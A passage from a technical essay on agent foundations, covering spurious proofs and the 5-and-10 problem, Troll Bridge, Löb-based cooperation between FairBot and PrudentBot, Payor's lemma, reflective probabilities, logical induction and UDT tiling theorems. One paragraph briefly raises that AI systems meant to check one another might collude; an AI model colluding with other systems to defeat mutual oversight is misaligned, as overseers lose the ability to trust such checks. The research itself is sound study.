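1. If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5, because S promises 5 for that bill and 0 for the other.
2. The first half of S is then true, since A = 5 and U = 5.
3. The second half is true too. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
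4. So □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

If its search runs long enough, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5. The proof is valid and S is true, so the agent believes nothing false. Its mistake is to treat "if A = 10 then U = 0" as a prediction of what it would get by taking the $10, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Researchers call such a proof spurious. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* identifies the unusual step: proving a claim makes it true, because the agent acts on the proof. The argument doesn't rely on the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

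According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Fallenstein was the first to notice the problem. It arose in updateless decision theory (UDT), whose formal versions choose an action by working out what follows from each possible output of the agent's program. In the post's example, a malicious helper gives the agent a proof that some action is best. The agent checks the proof, takes that action if the proof is valid, and otherwise works out the answer itself. Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the helper's proof is valid.

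Without a malicious helper, the result depends on which proof the agent finds first. A very short proof shows that taking the $10 bill brings $10, so an agent that tries short proofs first will probably choose correctly. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* agrees about simple cases but points out that nothing guarantees the agent will find this proof first. In a more complicated world, it may be long, and the spurious proof may come first.

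### The chicken rule

The usual repair relies on a side effect of spurious proofs. T can prove from the set-up that if A = 10 then U = 10. If T also proves that if A = 10 then U = 0, then T proves that A is not 10, which settles which bill the agent won't take before the agent has chosen.

Under the chicken rule, the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Suppose T proved that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would find the proof and take the $10. T could also prove that the agent takes it, by a step-by-step trace of the agent's program, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove that the agent won't take the $10, and so it does not prove S either.

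If an agent always finishes its calculation, T can prove which action it takes, if only by tracing the program step by step. The chicken rule excludes such proofs only up to the length the agent searches, so this search must go well beyond the length of the proofs the agent later uses to compare its options.

The rule also fails when a payoff depends on what T can prove. Suppose the first option pays $10 unless T proves that the agent won't choose it, in which case it pays nothing. The second option always pays $5. If T is consistent, the chicken rule ensures that T has no such proof, so the first option would pay $10. But to prove this, T would have to prove that it has no such proof, and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent T can't do. The agent therefore never finds a proof that the first option pays $10, and takes the $5.

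### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* turns this weakness into a story. An agent can stay where it is for a payoff of 0 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 10. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses and T is inconsistent, for a payoff of −10. Let C be "the agent crosses" and B be "the payoff is −10". T can reason:

1. Suppose T proves C → B, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. An agent that has proved C → B crosses only if it has also proved that crossing brings a higher payoff.
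3. Since the agent crosses, T can prove C by running the agent's program. T therefore proves that the payoff is −10 and also that it is higher, so T is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so B is true.
5. This shows that □(C → B) → (C → B). By Löb's theorem, T proves C → B.

The agent finds this proof, sees that staying brings 0, and stays. If T is consistent, the bridge was safe all along.

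The chicken rule doesn't help. If the agent crossed because it had proved that it wouldn't, T would again be inconsistent and the troll would act. Making crossing the default for an agent that has proved nothing about the bridge doesn't help either, because the argument gives the agent a proof to act on.

*Troll Bridge* compares this with the smoking lesion, an old problem in decision theory. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Evidential decision theory favours actions that are correlated with good outcomes, so it advises against smoking, even though giving up doesn't remove the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, because it would make both the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge.

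One defence of evidential decision theory is that a person who feels the urge to smoke already has the unwelcome evidence that smoking would provide. A proof-based agent has no comparable evidence to consult, because it cannot determine in T whether T is consistent.

Some readers find the agent's caution reasonable. To cross, it would need a proof that the bridge is safe, which would amount to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent theory can do that. This correctly describes the agent's design, but it doesn't make the bridge dangerous. Another suggestion is to distrust any proof that assumes T is inconsistent along the way. That would require a very unusual logic, since ordinary reasoning often draws conclusions from assumptions that turn out to be impossible.

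### Two FairBots

The same step from □φ to φ can produce cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so game theory predicts that both will defect.

The prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two identical CliqueBots both get 2. But even adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

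*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which can cooperate with opponents that aren't exact copies of it. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let P be "the first FairBot cooperates" and Q be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA then proves each of these lines:

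1. □Q → P and □P → Q, from the two programs.
2. □(P ∧ Q) → (□P ∧ □Q), since a proof of both claims gives a proof of each.
3. □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q), from lines 1 and 2.
4. P ∧ Q, by Löb's theorem.

Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

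Two FairBots cooperate because each one cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also considers a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. To see why, let D be the statement "both CUPODs defect". If D has a proof, each CUPOD finds that the other will defect, so it defects too. Therefore □D → D, and D follows by Löb's theorem. Each CUPOD gets a payoff of 1, compared with 2 for each FairBot in a pair.

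Critch argues that when two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither can collect 3 by printing "defect" once the other has decided to cooperate. A program that would print "defect" at the last moment has different source code from a FairBot, so its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates.

### Why neither needs to trust the other's theory

To approve A0, A1 needed □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b, and those implications were true only because T is sound. FairBot needs just one implication of this form, which is true because of how the programs are written. PA can prove from the code that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, without assuming that its other theorems are true.

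The two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different theories. Barasz and colleagues show that it is enough for both theories to include a common part, such as PA, that can carry out the argument and prove that both theories include it. For example, one FairBot might use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These theories contradict each other, but the four-line proof uses only PA, so both programs find it and cooperate.

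FairBot's protection against cheats depends on its theory, PA. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does, so it is unexploitable if PA is sound. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, requires only that PA prove no falsehoods about what the programs do. If the opponent's program always halts, consistency is enough, since any actual defection could be proved in PA by tracing the program's run.

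The FairBot whose theory implies that PA is inconsistent lacks this protection. An opponent could search PA for a contradiction and cooperate only if it found one. The FairBot's theory proves that the search will succeed, so the FairBot cooperates, but the opponent finds no contradiction and does not cooperate.

FairBot also can't prove in PA that it is unexploitable. Against a program that always defects, it would have to prove that PA contains no proof that the program cooperates, which would imply that PA is consistent. As with Bot∗, the designers have to judge the theory by reasoning outside it.

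### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

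CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. The test needs the extra axiom so that opponents like FairBot can pass. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

When two PrudentBots meet, the stronger theory proves that each defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that this proof exists. Since both pass this test, each cooperates if PA proves that the other does. This is FairBot's rule, so Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. The table shows each program's payoff against four opponents.

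| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that some test involving a third program is necessary for "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. A modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot. They also found obstacles to several natural ways of defining a best modal agent, so PrudentBot improves on FairBot but is not an optimum.

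### Programs with a limit on proof length

FairBot as defined so far may search forever. A program that has to answer needs a limit on its search, and that limit can affect what it does. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD playing against DefectBot. If CUPOD searches proofs of at most 10 characters, it finds no proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds such a proof and defects.

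Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let FairBotₖ be the version of FairBot that searches for proofs up to that limit. Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem covers this program, but the ordinary form doesn't, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length.

If T ⊢ ∀k (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)), then for some number K, T ⊢ p(k) for all k > K.

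The theorem depends on some assumptions about proof length:

- T can write the number k in about log k characters, using digits instead of a string of successor symbols. It also allows abbreviations, so that a long expression has to appear only once.
- If φ has a proof of k characters, T can prove □ₖφ in at most E(k) characters, for some computable function E. T also proves □ₖφ → □_{E(k)}□ₖφ, which is internal necessitation with lengths attached.
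- f(k) grows faster than E applied to any multiple of log k.

The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of the length of each step. The argument is the same for every k, so T can prove it once for all k. Substituting a particular k then lengthens the proof by little more than the number of digits in k. For k = 10¹² that is 13 digits, so a limit of 10¹² characters can leave plenty of room for the proof.

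For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself" and f(k) is k. FairBot's code implies □ₖp(k) → p(k), so FairBotₖ cooperates with itself whenever k is large enough. Critch extends this result to two different programs with different limits. The extension requires each program to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and to search further when its opponent's source code is longer.

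Nobody has a useful figure for how large k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem, along with a gap in the original argument. Critch's proof compares how fast various lengths grow, and T has to prove these comparisons, since their truth alone is not enough. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak theory and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

### Machine-checked games

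Two projects formalised this work in Lean in 2026. A library by A. M. Berns covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, without limits on proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues formalised programs with such limits in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). They see cooperation partly as a danger, since AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude instead.

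Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific theory, PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and measured proof length in symbols. They then proved the bounded form of Löb's theorem for this theory, which required proving the version of internal necessitation that Critch had assumed. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the number of symbols needed to certify a proof is proportional to the proof's length. The Lean proof gives a much larger bound, a polynomial of degree 16, but this is still small enough when the proofs to certify are only a little longer than the digits of k.

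That step took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and statements. A reader who trusts Lean and the *Foundation* library needs to check only ten definitions.

The project covers 12 programs and settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings, including each program against itself. One of these, FairBotₖ against CUPOD with the same limit, was an open problem from Critch and colleagues. CUPOD is FairBotₖ with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. The two actions differ in the theory only by name, so exchanging the names turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since FairBotₖ is unexploitable, it defects for every k, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

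The formalisation also corrected a mistaken claim by Critch and colleagues that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is also provable, because DIMCID provably does not cooperate. DIMCID finds a proof of this and defects. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. The five-and-ten problem arises in the same way, except that the spurious proof there is about money instead of the opponent.

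The other nine pairs remain undecided. In each, one program must prove within its limit that another program's search fails. For example, one "troll" program searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It therefore cooperates with FairBotₖ. But FairBotₖ cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that the troll's search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

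T can always prove such a failure by checking every candidate, but that proof is enormous. Whether a short proof exists depends on an open question about proof length. For each n, T can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0, but logicians don't know whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues therefore state both possible results for each of the nine pairs. If the short proof exists, FairBotₖ and the troll both cooperate, and otherwise FairBotₖ defects.

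The same question arises for PrudentBot. When Duclaux and colleagues gave both of its tests the limit k, they could not determine whether it cooperates with itself. The unbounded version uses a stronger theory to prove that a search fails. A natural substitute in the bounded version is to allow much longer proofs in the test about DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs "with the right parameters", but nobody has yet shown what those parameters are for PrudentBot.

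### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation that doesn't use Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma states that if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. The proof, as *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* presents it, has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
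4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

For a group of programs, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group can prove that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. This holds if each member follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove □x → x", and the lemma then shows that everyone cooperates. The members may use different theories that extend PA, if □ means "provable in every member's theory".

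Under this rule, a member that could prove that x has no proof would cooperate with a group that includes a defector, because □x → x would follow trivially. Without limits on proof length, the second incompleteness theorem prevents this, since a consistent T can't prove that anything is unprovable. With limits, T can prove that x has no short proof by checking all the short proofs. A member that accepts very long proofs of □x → x, where □ covers only short ones, could therefore cooperate with a defector.

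In ordinary provability logic, Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem apply to exactly the same sentences. If we read □x as belief in x and □(□x → x) as trust in that belief, then trust implies belief by Löb's theorem. Line 2 of Payor's proof gives the converse, so trust and belief are equivalent.

Trust and belief are not equivalent for an agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs. A weather forecaster can be nearly certain that her forecasts are accurate and still give rain a chance of only 5%, so she trusts her forecasts without believing that it will rain. Cooperation that depends on Löb's theorem may therefore fail between such agents. It is also sensitive to small differences between theories. An agent that considers both PA and a slightly stronger theory almost certainly sound shouldn't care much which one it uses, yet that choice determines whether PrudentBot can cooperate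 with itself.

Payor's lemma is more likely than Löb's theorem to hold for uncertain agents because its proof assumes less. Suppose □x means "x has a probability of at least 90%". Line 2 then requires only that a statement be at least as probable as anything that provably implies it, and line 5 requires only that proved statements have a probability of 1. Any sensible assignment of probabilities meets both conditions, and the proof works if T can verify that the agents' assignment does. Löb's proof needs the full distribution principle, which can fail here because y may have a probability of only 80% when x → y and x each have a probability of 90%. Löb's proof also needs internal necessitation, which would require agents to be sure of their own probabilities.

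The lemma doesn't yet give agents a general method for choosing what to do. The group's rule works because somebody has already chosen x as the goal. An agent that made □x → x true for a bad x would bring about x just because it expected x, like the agent that takes the $5. A general method would have to find a good x, and agree on it with the other agents, before applying the lemma.

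## Trusting a successor by probability instead of proof

By Löb's theorem, a proof-based agent that trusts its own proofs of a statement must already believe the statement. A weather forecaster, however, can trust her forecasts and still doubt that it will rain. An agent that reasons with probabilities might therefore be able to trust its own later beliefs, or a successor's, without having to accept any of them in advance.

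### Where Löb's theorem fails

Löb's theorem fails if we replace "φ is provable" with "I give φ a probability of at least 90%". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013. The counterpart of the theorem would be that if an agent can prove "if I give φ at least 90%, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. The contradiction ⊥ is a counterexample, provided the agent knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

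1. The agent proves ¬⊥.
2. It can therefore prove that it gives ¬⊥ a probability above 95%.
3. So it can prove that it gives ⊥ less than 5%.
4. "I give ⊥ at least 90%" is then provably false. A false statement implies anything, so the agent proves "if I give ⊥ at least 90%, then ⊥".

The agent has proved the trust statement for ⊥ without proving ⊥. PA can't do this when the trust statement is about provability, because it would have to prove that ⊥ has no proof in PA.

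The usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at internal necessitation. An agent that assigns a sentence a probability of exactly 90% can be certain that it assigns more than 89.9%, or more than 89.99%, but not that it assigns at least 90%. The proof therefore shows only that φ would follow if the Löb sentence L had a slightly higher probability than the one L refers to, which is not enough to prove L.

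Armstrong's argument removes an obstacle, but as Demski and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that any agent approves its successor. It also assumes that probabilities with the required properties exist. And it doesn't give the agent the trust statement for every φ, because the argument that ruled out a soundness schema for any redefined notion of provability still applies, with D now equivalent to "I give D less than 90%".

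I don't think this last limit matters much. Someone whose 90% beliefs are well calibrated expects one in ten of them to be wrong, so "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true" is too strong a requirement. It is more sensible to trust that φ is about 90% likely, given that I will later believe it to 90%.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that suitable probabilities exist. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (MIRI, 2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory has no formula for its own truth.

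*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* considers ways to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a language. A guide to the paper, *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, explains its main requirement, coherence, in terms of models. Each model of a theory T gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence φ is the total weight of the models in which φ is true, so every theorem of T has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0.

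The language also contains a symbol for the assignment itself. Let P(φ) be the actual probability of φ, and P⌜φ⌝ the expression for it inside the language. The reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

If an agent has these probabilities and one of them lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it lies between them.

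To see why the bounds have to leave some room, consider a sentence W that is true exactly when you assign it a probability below 0.3. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists, with W ↔ P⌜W⌝ < 0.3.

- If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that P⌜W⌝ < 0.3. That is what W says, so P(W) would be 1.
- If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that P⌜W⌝ > 0.3. W would be false, so P(W) would be 0.
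- P(W) must therefore be exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that P⌜W⌝ lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and between any closer bounds, but not which side of 0.3 it is on. It gives 30% to the possibility that P⌜W⌝ is slightly below 0.3, which makes W true, and 70% to the possibility that it is 0.3 or slightly more.

If the principle also covered exact values, the agent would be certain that P⌜W⌝ is 0.3. W would then be false, so P(W) would be 0 rather than 0.3.

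The models that make up the 30% are nonstandard. In them, P⌜W⌝ is less than 0.3 but greater than 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on, and no ordinary number fits that description.

### A fixed point that is an assignment

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For each coherent assignment P that gives the theorems of T probability 1, the proof considers the set of all such assignments that also give probability 1 to the correct bounds on P's values. The members of this set describe P accurately, though their own values may differ from P's. An assignment that belongs to its own set describes itself accurately, so it satisfies the reflection principle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists because each set is nonempty, contains every mixture of any two of its members, and contains all its limit points.

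Considering W alone, suppose P(W) is p. If p is below 0.3, every assignment that describes P accurately gives W probability 1. If p is above 0.3, they all give W probability 0. If p is exactly 0.3, they can give W any probability from 0 to 1, because the bounds don't determine which side of 0.3 the value is on. Only 0.3 is therefore among its own permitted values. Negation has no fixed point when the only values are true and false, but probabilities allow one in between.

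The diagonal lemma also yields a fixed point, but that fixed point is a single sentence, built by a substitution that a program can carry out. Awkward sentences like W are built this way. Kakutani's theorem instead yields probabilities for all sentences at once, under which none of the awkward sentences causes a contradiction, but its proof gives no method for finding those probabilities.

No program could calculate these probabilities. If one could, we could go through all the sentences in order and add either the sentence or its negation to T, each time picking one whose probability, given the earlier choices, is above a third. This would never lead to a contradiction, since contradictions have probability 0. The result would be a consistent theory that settles every sentence and whose axioms a program can recognise, and Gödel showed that no such theory contains arithmetic. The argument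 applies to every coherent assignment, whether or not it describes itself. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* considers the weaker goal of a program that makes a series of guesses about each probability and eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

Even with these probabilities, an agent that satisfies the reflection principle can't be certain of the principle as a general statement. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the agent can't even give a positive probability to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey the general principle. Suppose the agent gave the combined claim a 10% chance, and let W′ be W with 0.95 in place of 0.3. As before, P(W′) has to be 0.95. But if the combined claim is true, W′ is false, because an agent that gave W′ less than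 0.95 would be certain of that fact and so certain of W′. The agent therefore gives W′ at least a 10% chance of being false, so P(W′) is at most 0.9, which contradicts the required 0.95. The agent knows each instance of the principle but can't accept the generalisation, much as PA, if consistent, proves of each number that it does not code a contradiction but can't prove that no number does.

### Logical induction

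An agent that has to act needs probabilities it can calculate, so it has to give up full coherence. Coherence is also the wrong standard for an agent with limited time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 as an example. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms, so a coherent assignment gives it probability 1 even if nobody has worked out the digit.

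Their alternative is a program called a logical inductor, which revises its probabilities every day while an ordinary theorem prover slowly lists the theorems of T. A program could eventually get every theorem right by giving each sentence probability 0 until the prover reaches it and then switching to 1, but it would be no help with anything still unproved. *Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) likewise treats convergence to coherent probabilities in the limit as a weak guarantee. A logical inductor has to meet a stronger requirement, which is stated in terms of a market.

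Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability of φ on day n, and treat it as a price. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.5, anyone can buy or sell a share in φ for 50 cents, and the share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A trader is a program that reads each day's prices and places orders, with a running time on day n bounded by a polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits them.

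Suppose a fast program prints one theorem a day, each with an enormously long proof, and the market keeps pricing these theorems at 90 cents or less. A trader could buy a share in each theorem when it appears and collect $1 when its proof arrives, making at least 10 cents every time. No trader can do this forever, so the first-day prices of successive theorems must approach $1, long before the proofs arrive.

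Garrabrant and colleagues proved that some program meets this standard. Their construction combines all the traders into one large firm, with a budget for each so that none can run up unlimited losses. Every day the program has to find prices at which the firm can't make money. It can do this using a rule that raises each price if the firm wants to buy at that price and lowers it if the firm wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't profit. The theorem requires the firm's orders to change without sudden jumps as prices change, and the definition of a trader ensures this.

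Each day involves only finitely many sentences, and approximate prices are good enough. A brute-force search can therefore find suitable prices, which was not possible for Kakutani's fixed point. The firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so it never makes more than $1 in total.

A logical inductor can also handle self-reference. Let Wₙ be the sentence "my price on day n is below 30 cents". The price of Wₙ on day n tends to 30 cents as n grows. If traders could tell that the price would be below 30 cents, they would buy, and if they could tell it would be above, they would sell. The price settles so close to 30 cents that no trader can tell which side it is on.

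*Logical Induction* shows that a logical inductor for PA comes to assign probability close to 1 to the claim that a particular search for a contradiction in PA will fail, even if the search is extremely long. But its probability for "PA is consistent" never approaches 0 or 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove that statement.

### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

A natural condition for trusting your future beliefs is that you don't expect them to move in a particular direction. Logical inductors satisfy this in the limit, since the probability they assign to a sentence today approaches the expected value of the probability they will assign to it later. But the condition is too weak. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes someone who gives φ 50% and expects to become certain of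 φ if it is false and of ¬φ if it is true. This person meets the condition, because they expect the later probability to average 50%, but they also expect it to be wrong whether φ is true or false.

The self-trust theorem excludes this. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences that a fast program can write out, and for each day n let f(n) be some later day. Then

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ].

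Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n. 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 1 if the later probability is clearly above the threshold pₙ, 0 if it is not above pₙ, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above. ≳ means "is at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the inductor sees a 10% chance that it will later give φ more than that. Setting aside the borderline cases and the error, the theorem says that the chance of φ being true *and* the inductor later being this confident is at least 9.5%. In other words,

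P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > 0.95) is at least about 0.95.

The inductor can satisfy this while giving φ only a 12% chance today, so it can trust without believing, as the forecaster does.

The gradual threshold is necessary because of sentences like W. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ is below 0.5". Anyone who learns that the later probability is 0.5 or more knows that φ is false, so the theorem fails with a sharp threshold. With a gradual one, the inductor has only approximate information about its later probability, which isn't enough to improve on that probability.

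This is the closest thing to □φ → φ that any of these systems has for its own reasoning, but an agent deciding whether to switch on a particular successor today can't rely on it. The error shrinks only as n grows, and the known bounds on how fast it shrinks are poor. *Logical Induction* points out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero, so the definition guarantees nothing about any particular day, including the day of the decision.

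The error also matters more for unlikely events. If the inductor assigns a 1% probability to later becoming confident in φ, and the error is 2%, the inequality does not restrict its current probability for φ conditional on that later confidence. Building an unfamiliar kind of successor is likely to involve many events that the agent has rarely or never seen. Finally, the theorem covers only the later prices of the same inductor, not a successor that works differently, and a logical inductor doesn't choose actions.

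### The first attempts to get tiling from it

In 2018, researchers tried to use this self-trust to get an agent to approve a successor. Each day, their agent chooses whichever of two actions a logical inductor expects to yield more utility. It can also hand over its next k choices to another algorithm, B. Because later actions matter less and less, the researchers rescaled the utilities to keep the differences from shrinking to zero. They proved that for any fixed k, the expected gain from handing over to B tends to zero or less, so in the long run the agent has no reason to replace itself with B.

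The proof assumes that the agent learns to value "whatever I do next" as highly as the specific action it will take, even if something else chose its last few actions. The result also has severe limits.

B's choices can't depend on the environment or on the inductor's prices, so the agent can calculate them in advance. The agent is therefore comparing itself with something it can simulate, whereas the Vingean principle requires an agent to trust successors it can't simulate.

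The number k also can't grow with time. The agent's trust at each step of a handover has an error that eventually disappears, but a handover that keeps getting longer keeps adding steps whose errors haven't disappeared yet. The researchers compared this to swimming to an island that keeps moving further away. A swimmer who never stopped would get there, but one who isn't quite sure of continuing at every stroke may reasonably decide not to start.

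A third difficulty is that the agent gets almost no evidence about actions it never takes. It may badly misjudge the effect of rewriting its own code and never find out, because it never does the rewrite.

### Updateless decision theory

Demski and colleagues set logical induction aside at first and study an agent with one fixed set of probabilities. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A design tiles if an agent with that design trusts its future self. The definition of trust also covers a person who decides to leave an AI system as it is, and an AI system that is willing to let people modify it.

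Most decision theories give an agent reasons to modify itself. Suppose that Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. But an agent that takes account of what it has seen will refuse after heads, since paying would then only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it pays.

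Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. In every situation, a UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, judging its options by its original probabilities. It therefore pays after heads without having to rewrite itself.

Dai produced two versions. Let u be the agent's utility, and let a policy be a list of the agent's responses to every situation it might face.

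- UDT 1.0: in situation o, take the action a with the highest E(u | my response to o is a).
- UDT 1.1: follow the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

The difference shows up when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button. We then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second try, and ask it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

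UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability q, then green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q, so it prefers red when q is above ⅔. An agent that initially expects to press red will press red both times and get $5. If it could also use the first try to rewire itself to press green on the second, it would do so and collect $10, so UDT 1.0 does not tile in this case.

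### Three tiling theorems

In the model of Demski and colleagues, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way in some other situation. Each such action is paired with one that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron is paired with the robot pretending to do so.

Theorem 1 shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the agent's utility depends only on what it does and not on how it came to do it. This assumption, called Policy Fairness, allows an environment to punish an agent for walking east but not for being written in C++. Some assumption like this is necessary, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves. The theorem follows because any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some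 policy without it, and Policy Fairness makes the two equally good.

Demski and colleagues are understandably not very satisfied with this. UDT 1.1 goes against the Vingean principle because it chooses every response it will ever make in a single calculation, leaving no later decisions for it to trust.

Theorem 2 shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action either, if we also assume Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button example violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, yet each green press looks worse to an agent that expects the other press to be red.

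In the proof, the agent's policy is no better than the version of it without self-modification, so by Policy Coordination, no self-modifying action can look better than what that version would do instead. But the agent trusts its decisions only because we assumed that they never get stuck in a bad pattern, an assumption that Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable".

**Theorem 3** reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 in a way that requires the agent to reason about how it will decide. Suppose the agent acts today and again tomorrow. The theorem has five assumptions:

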